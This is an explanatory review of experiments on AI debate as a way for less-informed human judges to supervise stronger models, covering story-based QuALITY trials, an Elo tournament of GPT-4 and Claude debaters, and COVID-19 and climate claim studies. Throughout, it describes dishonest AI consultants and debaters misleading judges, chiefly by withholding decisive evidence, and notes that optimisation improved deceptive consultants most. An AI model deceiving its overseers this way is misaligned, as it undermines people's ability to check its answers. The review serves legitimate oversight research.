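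In their feedback meetings, the participants worked out subtler tactics for consultancy. A dishonest consultant could say the story contained no evidence for the other answer, or act cooperative when the judge grew suspicious. Judges learned to argue the opposing case to the consultant themselves, and to ask for passages by their position in the text.

That last tactic worked in a session about a story called *Muck Man*, in which doctors alter people's bodies to suit other planets. The judge had to identify the main benefit of becoming such a "changeling", and the consultant defended the wrong answer, superhuman powers. The judge noticed gaps between the quoted passages and asked the consultant to fill them. When the consultant skipped part of one, the judge demanded it "COMPLETELY". According to the missing text, hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling, which made sense only if the correct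 answer, efficient labour and shorter prison sentences, was true. The judge's confidence in that answer rose from 25% to 90%, but the session took nine rounds. The researchers call this outcome atypical.

### Why judges got answers wrong

Michael and colleagues read every human session that ended in a wrong answer and labelled the causes, often more than one per session. The percentages are consistent with 24 debates and 25 consultancies, so one session changes a percentage by about four points. These were the main causes.

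| Cause | Wrong debates | Wrong consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Honest side did not present important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 38% | 20% |
| Dishonest side played to a false intuition of the judge's | 29% | 24% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Honest side did not answer the opponent | 21% | 0% |
| Judge misread the question | 17% | 4% |
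| Faulty question | 13% | 4% |
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | 52% |

In half of the failed consultancies, the dishonest consultant withheld the decisive passage, so the judge had to guess that it existed and ask for it. In a debate, the honest side can quote it. But honest debaters overlooked important evidence in nearly half of the failed debates, even though they had the full text of the story.

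A quarter of the failed debates ended after the opening statements, before either side could reply to the other. In another 8%, the judge switched sides and immediately ended the debate, so nobody could challenge the new reasoning. In one debate that ended too soon, the judge had to decide whether a character named Robert feels anything about killing Peter. The honest debater quoted Robert describing a tear on his cheek. The judge found the case thin, gave a 70% probability to the answer that cold logic had won Robert over completely, and stopped because there was "likely to be no follow up".

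The researchers think judges stopped early because another round took time and effort, which the scoring rule did not account for. They propose making judges wait one more round after the openings or after changing their minds. That seems sensible, but nobody knows how much it would help. The researchers labelled only the failures, so the figures do not show how often a judge stopped after one round and was right.

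In two of the failed debates, the honest debater said something false and the opponent exposed it. One was about *Stalemate in Space*, a story in which a woman named Evelyn deceives a mind-reading officer. The debater defending the correct answer claimed that another woman had carried out a shooting. The opponent pointed out that Evelyn and the officer were the only people on the balcony, and the judge ended up 99% confident in the wrong answer. Irving and colleagues had wanted judges to vote automatically against a debater caught lying. Michael and colleagues let judges decide whether to do so, because even honest debaters sometimes misread the story. The judges still usually punished obvious lies.

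Some questions had no right answer among the options. One asked for the specialties of two doctors, and the options were "Blood, Brain" and "Unknown". One debater immediately pointed out that the story plainly gives their specialties as medicine and surgery. The two sides ended up arguing about what the question writer had been thinking, and the judge chose "Unknown", the official answer, with 60% confidence.

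### Weaknesses of the experiment

The researchers did not run the four conditions at the same time. They developed the consultancy format only in June 2023 and added GPT-4 in July, when some participants had left and others had joined. When the regular feedback meetings began, the group had plenty of practice with human debates but was still learning how to handle consultants. Judges' inexperience with consultancy may therefore have exaggerated the advantage of debate.

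Michael and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say they were collecting as much data as they could with limited staff and engineering time. They checked whether some stories or questions were so easy or so hard that they decided the outcome, and found little sign of it. Another check, which accounts for differences in judges' skill, also supports the main result, but it cannot correct for everyone having had more practice with one format.

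Members of the research team also debated and judged. The software hid participants' names until a session was over, but the researchers knew what the experiment was meant to test and had unusual reasons to be careful. The two most successful judges got all 36 of their human debates right, and a co-author later said they were Michael and himself. Without those 36 debates, accuracy in human debate falls from 84% to about 80%. The 74% for consultancy may include sessions the same two people judged, so comparing it with the 80% isn't fair, but the drop shows how much the result depends on a few individuals. The co-author was more hopeful, concluding that more careful judging could raise accuracy in debate to at least 90%.

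The judges also started out nearly undecided in 91% of debates, giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. Michael and colleagues did not test debate against strong existing views or confirmation bias, and they list this among the problems to solve. Carro and colleagues later recruited 507 people as judges for a set of experiments in which about half began with a false belief about the topic.

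Another objection, from Elasky and colleagues, is that open consultancy, where the consultant picks the answer to defend, is a cleaner baseline. Julian Michael replies that a judge could then score well just by deferring to the consultant, which makes it hard to see what the supervision adds. He argues that if the consultant may choose an answer, the debaters should be allowed to choose theirs too. The 50/50 version gives both methods the same starting point, and he never meant it as a practical way of getting answers from an AI system.

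### The dispute over the size of the effect

One sceptical reader argued online that the result was effectively negative. The reader pointed out that the error bars were wide and that only one difference among the four conditions was significant, with a p-value just below 0.05. The reader doubted debate but had still expected a larger effect, and suspected that academic incentives would have led the researchers to call almost any result promising.

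Another reader answered the charge of spin by pointing out that the same group had already published two papers whose titles said debate did not help. Julian Michael said he considered the result positive. He wrote that the comparison between human debate and human consultancy was the one the group had cared about from the start, because they expected a clear difference there. They therefore did not correct for testing several differences at once. Correcting for even two comparisons would have raised the p-value to about 0.08.

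Michael also gave reasons why a useful method might show only a modest gain. Each human debate took about two hours of people's combined time, which kept the sample small. The debaters' only advantage over the judge was access to a story that takes about half an hour to read, and he expects debate to help more as the expertise gap widens. When the gap is this small, a patient judge can learn much of what they need by questioning a consultant. He therefore preferred to view the result as a trade-off between accuracy and effort, with debate giving better answers in fewer rounds.

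The sceptic is right that the evidence is thin, but a ten-point gain with fewer rounds and better calibration is not a negative result. In a talk a year later, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) still took the experiment as evidence that developers should use debate for hard tasks once models argue well enough for it to matter, with the caveat that the experiment covered only one kind of task.

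## People judging debates between language models about hidden stories

The GPT-4 debaters of 2023 quoted little and repeated themselves. Khan and colleagues tried to make language models argue better, then tested them on human judges. The group included Bowman and researchers from University College London and the AI company Anthropic. Their paper won a Best Paper award at ICML 2024, one of the main machine learning conferences.

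### How the models prepared their arguments

Both debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, one of OpenAI's strongest models in late 2023. To get better arguments, the researchers used best-of-16 sampling, in which the debater wrote 16 versions of its argument on each turn. A preference model, another copy of GPT-4-Turbo that could not see the story, read each version next to a dummy reply ("My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong") and estimated how likely it was to pick the debater's answer. The version with the highest estimate went into the debate.

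In one example, the narrator of a story, Corrigan, suspects that a man called Gorb is posing as an alien to get a job. In two of the versions, the debater argued that Corrigan does not see Gorb as a hero. In one, the debater quoted Corrigan's curt "Good-by, Mr. Gorb", and the preference model gave the debater's answer a probability of 99.98%. In the other, the debater quoted Corrigan admitting that he could appreciate Gorb's cleverness, which helps the opponent a little, and the probability was 95%. The procedure does not check whether an argument is true.

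The two debaters had identical instructions, with no hint about which answer was correct, and planned in a private scratchpad. Every debate had three rounds: an opening case, an attack on the opponent's case and a reply to the opponent's attacks. A debater could write up to 150 words per round and a consultant up to 300, so the judge read at most 900 words in either format. The quotation checker ignored punctuation and capitalization, and the judge's screen highlighted matching quotations in green and all others in yellow.

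The questions were about the Project Gutenberg stories in QuALITY and met a stricter standard than those in the HARD subset. Each question was included only if every reader without a time limit had answered it correctly and called it unambiguous. This should have removed many of the faulty questions that affected the 2023 experiment.

### Choosing judges without an answer key

Khan and colleagues recruited 30 fluent English speakers through the annotation company Pareto and paid them $35 an hour. In a week of training, the recruits answered 24 easy questions about magazine articles and saw the correct answer after each. The next week they answered 24 hard questions about stories, without feedback.

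The researchers selected judges by how often each recruit agreed with the consensus and how well each recruit explained the decisions. They didn't select for accuracy because debate is meant for questions to which nobody has the answers. They dropped everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement and everyone whose explanations they had rated "low", which left 21 judges. When they later checked the answers, ranking the recruits by accuracy gave almost the same order as ranking them by agreement. That is reassuring, but the method depends on the majority usually being right. If most recruits shared an error, this method would tend to remove the people who had avoided it.

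Training the judges to report honest confidence was harder. The researchers first showed them a score that rewarded good calibration, but many judges concluded that they could maximise it by being as confident as possible every time. The researchers removed the score and had the judges play a calibration game from the forecasting site Metaculus.

After five weeks of trial runs, the researchers gave every judge the same 47 test questions and collected 953 judgements over four weeks. The questions appeared in static and interactive versions of debate and consultancy, and each judge saw a given question in only one of these four formats. In interactive debate, the judge could comment after the first and second rounds. In interactive consultancy, the judge questioned the consultant, while in static consultancy GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions and the judge read the exchange.

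The software generated a new transcript for every judgement, so two people judging the same question in the same format read different arguments. Judges reported their confidence in steps of five percentage points up to 95%, could not choose 50%, and had to explain each decision. They did not learn whether they had been right.

### How accurate the judges were

The table gives judge accuracy for people and for model judges.

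| What the judge saw | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and options only | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

The advantage of debate was significant in the static version (p = 0.001) and narrowly so in the interactive one (p = 0.048). These 953 judgements come from only 21 people and 47 questions, so they carry less information than 953 independent ones would. In the trial runs, which used other questions and several variants of the debaters, debate also beat consultancy in every experiment that included both.

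The 60% accuracy for unaided judges comes from a separate experiment with 24 other questions and 480 judgements, so the gain of 28 points compares different sets of questions. Differences in difficulty are unlikely to explain much of the gain, because accuracy in static debate stayed between 86% and 92% across all the batches the researchers tried with GPT-4 debaters. The 60% is above chance, which suggests that people can sometimes guess the answer from the wording alone.

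Khan and colleagues did not test people who could read the full story. A model judge with the full text reached 92.5% accuracy. The readers who checked the HARD questions for QuALITY reached 89%, and Khan and colleagues expected people to do better on their stricter selection of questions. Debate seems to have raised the judges' accuracy most of the way to what they could have achieved by reading the story.

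Some of the gain must come from the quotations themselves. The researchers used a model judge to compare debates made of quotations alone, arguments alone, and both together. Quotations alone gave much higher accuracy than quotations with arguments, because the added prose helped the dishonest debater more. Arguments alone gave the lowest accuracy. The researchers kept the arguments because they are more natural for people to read, but never tested human judges with quotations alone. That gap is unfortunate, because in the 2022 result snippets helped people and arguments did not. The trial shows that people did better with a debate than with a single adviser, but not how much the arguing contributed.

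### Questions from the judge added nothing

Judges were equally accurate in static debates and in interactive ones, where they could question the debaters. This surprised Khan and colleagues. Michael and colleagues had thought questioning was one reason their own debates worked when the 2022 debates had not.

The judges in this trial, however, could intervene only twice, and the debate ended after three rounds, whereas judges in 2023 could continue for as long as they liked. The researchers found that debaters ignored the judge's concerns in only 5% of the debates that ended in a wrong answer.

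Judges' questions may have helped more in consultancy, where no opponent questions the consultant. Accuracy in debate was the same with and without interaction, so the weaker p-value in the interactive comparison suggests that consultancy did a little better when people asked their own questions. However, the researchers found no significant difference between the two versions. A model judge was slightly less accurate when it read interactive debates in which GPT-4-Turbo had asked the questions.

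If the result holds up, judges could save time by reading finished transcripts, which they can do whenever they like. In the interactive debates, they had to wait 30 to 60 seconds for the models to write each new round.

### Confident judgements were reliable

In static debate, the researchers discarded every judgement made with less than 75% confidence. That left 65% of the questions, and the judges were right on 94% of them. Since overall accuracy was 88%, the judges must have been right on about 77% of the discarded questions. They were too cautious on these, since they had reported at most 70% confidence in any of their answers.

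The 2023 judges were overconfident when they felt most certain. The new judges had practised calibration and could not report more than 95% confidence, which may have helped them avoid this. They were also better calibrated in debate than in consultancy, and debate was more accurate at every confidence threshold.

Pooling the judgements helped more. Khan and colleagues had between four and eight judgements for each question in each format. When they added up the judges' confidence in each answer and chose the answer with the higher total, accuracy in debate rose to between 95% and 98%. They could not tell why accuracy improved. Pooling can cancel out one judge's mistake, but each judge had also read a different debate, so a bad argument in one transcript may have mattered less.

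### Why the judges made mistakes

The researchers read all 161 sessions that ended in a wrong answer, roughly 57 debates and 105 consultancies. As in 2023, a wrong answer could have several causes, and the table lists the main ones.

| Cause | Wrong debates | Wrong consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Honest side chose poor quotations | 67% | 13% |
| Honest debater did not answer the opponent | 26% | – |
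| Correct answer hard to show with quotations | 26% | 5% |
| Judge misread the session or missed key evidence | 25% | 11% |
| Correct answer only implied by the story | 14% | 4% |
| Judge went along with a dishonest consultant who had no plausible evidence | – | 14% |
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | 74% |

In two thirds of the failed debates, the honest debater picked bad quotations. Often it left out a line from the story that proved the correct answer or disproved one of the opponent's claims. Debaters also wasted space by repeating quotations from earlier rounds. Khan and colleagues conclude that the debaters limited accuracy more than the judges did.

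Poor quotations matter more because judges relied heavily on quotations. Of the 16 judges who answered a survey during the trial runs, 81% said they mostly used quotations to decide. Three quarters found debates easier to judge than consultancies, and none said they usually decided after the first round.

As in 2023, dishonest consultants succeeded mainly by leaving things out. If a judge asked for contrary evidence and none appeared, the judge had no good way to tell whether the consultant was hiding it or none existed. Accuracy varied more from judge to judge in consultancy than in debate because some judges coped with dishonest consultants much better than others.

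### The tournament between debaters

The human trial used only one kind of debater, so the researchers ran a separate tournament with model judges to find out how judge accuracy changes as debaters get better. They made 20 debaters from GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3, all since surpassed. Some debaters wrote a single version of each argument, and others picked the best of up to 32. Some revised their arguments after reading a critique, and some combined selection with revision.

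The debaters met in 40 matches. In each match they debated 291 questions twice, swapping sides the second time, for a total of more than 23,000 debates. GPT-4-Turbo judged them because paying people to judge that many would have cost too much.

Khan and colleagues measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. If debaters A and B have ratings E_A and E_B, then

A's expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_B − E_A)/400)).

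Two debaters with equal ratings should each win half the time, and a debater rated 200 points above its opponent should win about 76% of the time. The researchers chose the ratings that best fit the actual results. They set the rating of plain Claude 2.1, which wrote one version of each argument and didn't revise it, to zero. Calculating the ratings doesn't require an answer key, because a win means only that the judge preferred the debater's answer, and both debaters defend each side equally often.

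The researchers then used the answer key to give each debater two more ratings, one for defending correct answers and one for defending wrong answers. Debaters were more persuasive when they defended correct answers, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings.

That explains how better debaters can make a judge more accurate. When a model debates a copy of itself, the judge is right whenever the copy with the correct answer wins. By the formula, the judge should be right about 64% of the time if the model's rating for correct answers is 100 points above its rating for wrong ones, and about 76% of the time if it is 200 points above. Accuracy rises only if better debating helps the honest copy more than the other, as it did in this tournament. The researchers confirmed the pattern by having each model debate itself on 400 other questions, where accuracy rose with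 the overall rating.

A plausible reason is that the honest side has more good evidence to find. The stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotations, while the weaker ones made up more of theirs. So being more persuasive in this tournament partly meant being better at finding relevant passages and quoting them correctly. A debater that persuaded judges through manipulation might not make them more accurate.

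The same pattern appeared when Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the debates. It was weaker when the researchers replaced the preference model with GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that makes a model follow instructions. A later test, in which the debaters' advantage was greater capability, also gives the pattern some support. *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates* reports that the judge's accuracy rose with the debaters' Elo rating when the judge had been fine-tuned (trained further for the task). Without fine-tuning, the judge did no better with any of the debaters than it did alone.

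More persuasive consultants, by contrast, made the judge less accurate. Suppose an honest consultant convinces the judge 90% of the time and a dishonest one 40% of the time. The judge is then right 90% of the time with the honest consultant and 60% of the time with the dishonest one, for an average of 75%. If practice raises the consultants' success rates to 92% and 60%, the judge's average accuracy falls to 66%.

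Dishonest consultants improved more than honest ones under best-of-N sampling. Khan and colleagues suggest that earlier training had made the models good at defending true answers but bad at defending false ones, so they had more room to improve at deception. Dishonest debaters could improve too, but their opponents were improving at the same time.

The tournament alone cannot show what would happen with much stronger systems. Elasky and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which every oversight method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. Debate started with the highest success rate, but it declined too.

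### What happened when people judged weaker debaters

Khan and colleagues also had people judge debaters of different strengths, in an extra experiment described in an appendix. It produced 519 judgements on 32 questions. One debater was Claude 2.1, using the best of four versions of each argument, and the other was GPT-3.5-Turbo, using the best of 16. Their ratings across all the model judges were 79 and −60, compared with 141 for the GPT-4-Turbo debater in the main trial.

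Human judges were less accurate with either of the two weaker debaters than in any experiment with GPT-4 debaters. The two models were also less persuasive as consultants, with a smaller difference in judge accuracy between honest and dishonest consultants. The human results are therefore consistent with those of the tournament.

But accuracy did not follow the ratings closely. The rating gap between Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo was 139 points, more than twice the gap between Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo, yet people were about equally accurate with the two weaker models. The researchers infer that different things persuade people and model judges, so a model judge's ranking may not predict well how people will respond.

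The weaker debaters also argued about different questions, so the size of the drop is uncertain, though its direction is probably right. Among the GPT-4 debaters, there is no clear sign that more optimisation helped people. The main trial used the most heavily optimised debaters and reached 88%, while at least one trial run with a less optimised version reached about 92%, again on different questions.

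The evidence from human judges is therefore only a comparison of one strong debater with two weak ones. It fits the scaling claim, but the steady rise in accuracy across 20 debaters was measured only with model judges.

### Limits of the experiment

Khan and colleagues acknowledge that future models may have advantages over their judges other than access to a hidden story. Their early attempts at debate without hidden text failed, although these used only models as judges. Arguments between GPT-4 debaters did not help Claude 2 answer exam-style questions from the MMLU benchmark. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the debaters seemed to know too little to make a persuasive case. When the paper appeared, some readers objected online that its title presented a result from one task as a general rule, and the researchers agreed that debate needed testing on other tasks.

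The models' training towards honesty, which may have made GPT-4 a poor liar in 2023, was a problem here too. Models defending a wrong answer sometimes admitted that it was wrong, even when their instructions told them not to. A concession gives the judge the answer and makes the method look better than it is. If the dishonest debater always conceded, judges would be 100% accurate, but the experiment would provide no evidence about how debate copes with deception. The researchers therefore chose the debaters' instructions based on how well the debaters persuaded the judge on both sides, rather than on judge accuracy. This made concessions less common, but the researchers say it remains unclear whether debate would work with models that are actually deceptive.

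The experiment also depended on verified quotations, without which a dishonest debater could have invented a different plot. The researchers expect useful debates on other subjects to need similar evidence, such as experimental data in physics. That may be hard to arrange when the evidence is spread across a scientific literature instead of contained in one short story. A model may also have learned information that doesn't come from any source it can cite, which a quotation tool couldn't verify.

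## Judges who already hold strong beliefs: COVID-19 and climate claims

The judges in the story experiments rarely had an opinion about the answer in advance. A person supervising a real AI system will often have a view already. If that view is wrong, the honest debater has to change the judge's mind, while the dishonest debater only has to agree with the judge.

Testing debate with judges who already hold strong beliefs requires questions that people strongly disagree about but that have reliable answers. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used factual claims about COVID-19. The team worked mainly at the University of California, Los Angeles, and included Julian Michael, who had led the 2023 experiment. Carro and colleagues later adapted the design for questions about unfamiliar science.

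### The claims, the judges and the debaters

The claims came from CheckCOVID, a dataset in which experts had checked each claim against scientific journal articles. GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, screened them against six criteria. For example, reliable sources had to be able to settle the claim, a false version of it had to sound plausible, and the answer could not depend heavily on the date. The researchers then reviewed the remaining claims by hand and kept 121, each either true or false.

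The researchers recruited judges through Prolific, a site where people take part in studies for pay. They surveyed 650 candidates about their COVID-19 beliefs, including where the virus came from and whether vaccines and masks work. The final group was 68 people in the United States. Half held mainstream views, in line with the scientific consensus, and half were sceptical of it.

Each judge first read a claim, called it true or false, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then took part in a three-round interactive debate or consultancy, with GPT-4o playing both debaters or the consultant. GPT-4o had reference sources for each claim and cited them in its arguments. Afterward, the judge answered again, with a new confidence rating and a written reason. The judge's first answer serves as the unaided baseline for each session.

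After removing poor-quality work, the researchers had 448 sessions of each format, each lasting about 11 minutes. Judges completed an average of 6.6 consultancies and 8.8 debates, which implies that all 68 people judged consultancies but only about 51 judged debates. Judges started with similar accuracy in both formats, so those who judged debates were not obviously better informed.

### What the reported gains measure

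The table gives judge accuracy on the COVID-19 claims.

| Judges and format | Sessions | First answer | Final answer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, debate | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% | +6.9 |
| All, consultancy | 448 | 61.4% | 60.0% | −1.4 |
| Mainstream, debate | 232 | 64.2% | 71.1% | +6.9 |
| Mainstream, consultancy | 227 | 63.4% | 55.9% | −7.5 |
| Sceptical, debate | 216 | 62.0% | 69.0% | +7.0 |
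| Sceptical, consultancy | 221 | 59.3% | 64.3% | +5.0 |

In their abstract, Rahman and colleagues report an improvement of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptical ones. Both figures compare final accuracy after debate with final accuracy after consultancy, although a reader could easily take them as gains over the judges' initial beliefs. Mainstream judges scored 71.1 after debate and 55.9 after consultancy, while sceptical judges scored 69.0 and 64.3.

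Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about seven points from their first answers. The difference between 15.2 and 4.7 comes from consultancy, which made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical judges more accurate.

Debate's ten-point lead over consultancy across all judges is statistically significant (p < 0.01), and so is its 15.2-point lead among mainstream judges. Its 4.7-point lead among sceptical judges is not (p = 0.2). The researchers also compared the two groups directly and found that the difference between their leads could be due to chance (p = 0.13), so the results don't establish that debate's advantage differs between them.

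The gain from first to final answer is more relevant to whether debate helps at all. After debates, judges switched from a wrong answer to a right one 74 times and from a right answer to a wrong one 43 times. A simple test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.005, although it does not account for each person judging several claims. The experiment had no condition in which judges read the sources without any argument, or simply reconsidered their answers. So some of the seven-point gain may come from the cited evidence, as the whole benefit did in the first 2022 experiment.

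After 11 minutes with two well-sourced debaters, judges' final accuracy was 70%. This is also well below the 84% and 88% that people reached in debates about stories.

### The addition of climate claims

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* first appeared in June 2025. In that version, people judged only COVID-19 claims, while AI models also judged climate claims. In the later version, which appeared at the machine learning conference NeurIPS at the end of that year, people judged claims on both topics, and debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 points.

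The ten-point advantage is the overall COVID-19 result, so the four-point advantage is presumably for climate. Debate did better on a second contested topic, which makes it less likely that the first result was peculiar to the pandemic. But four points is a small advantage. With accuracy around 65%, it would take roughly 1,100 sessions in each format to reach significance in a simple test, more than twice as many as in the COVID-19 study. The figures of 15.2 and 4.7 points are also for COVID-19.

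### Judges kept more of their correct answers

Judges may have done better with debate than with consultancy because they corrected more mistakes or because they kept more correct answers. For the COVID-19 claims, the published percentages are detailed enough to calculate how many answers changed in each direction.

| Judges and format | Wrong first answers corrected | Correct first answers abandoned |
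|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 36 of 83 (43%) | 20 of 149 (13%) |
| Mainstream, consultancy | 35 of 83 (42%) | 52 of 144 (36%) |
| Sceptical, debate | 38 of 82 (46%) | 23 of 134 (17%) |
| Sceptical, consultancy | 44 of 90 (49%) | 33 of 131 (25%) |

Across both groups, judges corrected 45% of their wrong answers after a debate and 46% after a consultancy. They abandoned 15% of their correct answers after a debate and 31% after a consultancy. The whole advantage of debate therefore came from judges who started with the correct answer and kept it.

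Rahman and colleagues stress this protective effect and call the switches from right to wrong "harmful". Protection is valuable because one of the main things debate should prevent is a persuasive system talking a supervisor out of a correct view. But it is different from correcting a biased judge, and the abstract's statement that debate helps sceptical judges "move toward accurate views" could be read as claiming that debate corrects bias.

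After debates, judges were three times as likely to abandon a wrong answer as a right one, so they were responding to something in the debates that pointed to the truth. A correction rate of 45% would not show this by itself, because judges who tossed a coin for their final answer would correct half of their mistakes and abandon half of their correct answers.

The consultancy figures average over very different situations. When an honest consultant disagreed with a judge who was wrong, the judge switched to the correct answer in 62 of 83 sessions (75%), a far higher rate than in debate. When a dishonest consultant supported the judge's mistake, only 17 of 90 judges corrected it. When a dishonest consultant challenged a correct answer, 71 of 140 judges abandoned it. An honest consultant with no opponent is therefore the best way to correct a false belief, but the judge has no way to know which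 consultants are honest.

Judges ended up with the wrong answer in 63% of sessions with a dishonest consultant, compared with 13% for the GPT-4 consultants of 2023. GPT-4o's greater skill at lying may explain only part of the difference, because some of its judges had believed the wrong answer before the session began, and the 2023 judges had no limit on questions.

### How strong the judges' beliefs were

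Debate can correct bias only if the judges were biased about these particular claims, and the evidence that they were is weak. Across both formats, sceptical judges, who doubted the scientific consensus on the pandemic, gave correct first answers 61% of the time, compared with 64% for mainstream judges, who accepted it.

A person's general outlook doesn't determine whether they will judge a specific claim correctly. Rahman and colleagues give the example of someone who rightly believes that masks protect against COVID-19 but may still misjudge a claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical ones. Similarly, "sceptical" judges hold certain views about the pandemic, but they don't necessarily lean towards the wrong answer on a given claim. Comparing the groups therefore cannot show whether debate works better for people who already lean towards the truth.

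The judges' initial confidence is a better guide because it is about the claim they were about to judge. Rahman and colleagues divided the sessions into three bands.

| Initial confidence | Final accuracy, debate / consultancy | Wrong answers corrected, debate / consultancy | Correct answers abandoned, debate / consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0–40) | 76.7% / 56.4% | 61.5% / 53.6% | 11.8% / 40.7% |
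| Moderate (40–70) | 66.7% / 56.3% | 50.0% / 46.5% | 20.2% / 35.6% |
| Strong (70–100) | 70.7% / 63.4% | 33.3% / 41.9% | 13.1% / 26.7% |

The judges in the bottom row who were wrong matter most to this experiment because they firmly held a false belief. Debate changed the minds of one in three of them, and consultancy slightly more, though the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.29). The surer judges had been of a mistaken answer, the less likely they were to correct it after a debate. The correction rate fell by almost half from the lowest confidence band to the highest.

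All three differences in abandoned answers are significant, but none of the differences in correction rates is. Rahman and colleagues report p < 0.01 for the higher final accuracy of confident judges after debate. That looks too strong for a gap of 7.3 points, because a simple test would not give p < 0.01 even if all 448 sessions in each format had involved confident judges. The overall difference is safer to rely on.

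After three rounds of text, debate changed the minds of one in three judges who were sure of a falsehood, while only 13% of equally confident judges who were right gave up their answer. This is a reasonable case for debate over no advice. It isn't a case for debate over consultancy as a way of correcting false beliefs, because there is no sign that a second adviser made these judges more likely to change their minds.

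### Why consultancy misled mainstream judges

Rahman and colleagues think the format explains the difference between the groups. In their view, a consultant who agrees with the judge reinforces the judge's belief, true or false, and one who disagrees often provokes resistance. Debate avoids both problems by showing the judge competing evidence. They suggest that this helps mainstream judges most, and that debate evens out the two groups' performance.

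The paper's own figures support the first half of this claim better than the second. Judges rarely changed their answer when the consultant agreed with them. But when the consultant disagreed, they switched in 133 of 223 sessions (60%), even though the researchers had chosen them for their strong beliefs.

Another explanation is that mainstream judges trusted the consultant more. When a dishonest consultant attacked their correct answer, mainstream judges kept it in 30 of 76 sessions and sceptical judges in 39 of 64. The gap was smaller with honest consultants, where mainstream judges ended up right in 86% of sessions and sceptical judges in 82%. People who accept expert consensus may be more willing to believe a fluent adviser who cites scientific papers, and people who distrust official accounts of a pandemic may also distrust a chatbot. If so, debate gave mainstream judges an opposing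 debater who raised the doubts that sceptical judges already had.

Mainstream and sceptical judges may not differ even here. Rahman and colleagues fitted a statistical model that accounted for politics, experience with language models and repeated judgements by the same person. After consultancy, the odds of a correct answer were 30% lower for mainstream judges than for sceptical ones, but the 95% range ran from 58% lower to 10% higher. After debate, the odds were almost equal, but the range was wide enough to allow for a sizeable difference in either direction. It is therefore plausible, but unproven, that debate evens out the two groups' performance.

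The transcripts help a little in choosing between these explanations. Rahman and colleagues had GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash identify the methods of persuasion in each session. The most common was presenting conflicting evidence, which both models found in about two thirds of debates and roughly half of consultancies. Appeals to emotion and attempts to build rapport were rare. Debaters pointed out a fallacy or inconsistency in only 7% to 8% of cases, although exposing flaws in the other side's reasoning is supposed to be the main strength of debate. Judges seem to have benefited mostly from seeing evidence for both sides, which fits the idea that mainstream judges had lacked a reason to doubt the consultant.

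### Confidence after the debate

Rahman and colleagues measured calibration with the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the judge's confidence as a fraction and o is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and judges scored 0.231 with debate and 0.335 with consultancy.

The difference is large, but the score for debate is not good. A judge who always reported 50% would score 0.25, and one who was right 70% of the time and always reported 70% would score 0.21. Judges were overconfident in both formats, especially when they reported more than 80% confidence. The confidence scale may have added to the problem because it started at 0, although someone who is less than 50% sure of one answer to a true-or-false question should choose the other.

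Judges who kept a wrong answer usually became more confident in it. For mainstream judges who did this, confidence rose by about 20 points after consultancy and 10 after debate, a significant difference. A combined score counts confidence in a right answer as positive and confidence in a wrong one as negative. After debate, it rose by about 15 points for both mainstream and sceptical judges. After consultancy, it fell by 12.6 points for mainstream judges and rose by 6.9 points for sceptical judges, though that rise was not significant.

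### Model judges given human personas

In a second study, Rahman and colleagues replaced the human judges with GPT-4o. They gave each model judge a persona that matched one of the human judges in age, sex, education, politics, COVID-19 beliefs and the kind of area where they lived. They also tested GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, without personas.

| Judge | Accuracy after debate |
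|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a persona that the debaters knew | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o with a persona that the debaters did not know | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B without a persona | 70.7% |
| Human judges | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 69.8% |

Both kinds of persona judge were significantly more accurate than the human judges (p < 0.01). The fairest figure to compare with the human judges' accuracy is 77.3%, because in both cases the debaters knew nothing about the judge. Telling the debaters whom they were addressing added only about a point. Every kind of judge was also more accurate with debate than with consultancy, by as much as 19 points for Qwen.

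Rahman and colleagues see this as a sign that model judges with personas could help to supervise advanced AI systems, though wider evidence is needed to tell whether models can replace human judges. It is odd that GPT-4o was about eight points more accurate with a persona than without one, since half of the personas held sceptical beliefs about the pandemic. GPT-4o was also both debater and judge, so the debaters' only extra information was in their sources. The score of 78.5% may therefore partly reflect what GPT-4o had already learned about COVID-19 in training.

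The personas did not make GPT-4o judge debates more like the people it was imitating. It agreed with the human judge 66.1% of the time with a persona and 67.9% without one. Two judges with these levels of accuracy would agree on about 61% of claims even if their errors were independent, so a model playing a vaccine sceptic is a poor way to predict what an actual vaccine sceptic would decide after a debate. In consultancy, however, personas raised agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%.

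## Debaters who know more than the judge: code and unfamiliar science

In the story experiments, the debaters' main advantage was that they could read a text the judge could not see. Two projects instead gave human judges questions on subjects the debaters understood better. In one, people who could not program judged debates about computer code. In the other, members of the public judged debates on scientific developments they knew little about.

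### Non-programmers judging code

Bowman's group at New York University ran the code project in 2024. The group reasoned that if people who knew nothing about programming could judge these debates accurately, human experts might be able to supervise AI systems that understand things no human does. It dropped the project after two small pilots and explained why in *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*.

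Judges saw a short function (a self-contained piece of code), an input, and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output the function would produce. GPT-4 had generated the wrong output, which was meant to be plausible. Judges could see the whole function, but a non-programmer would struggle to read it. They could search the web and question the models for as many turns as they liked.

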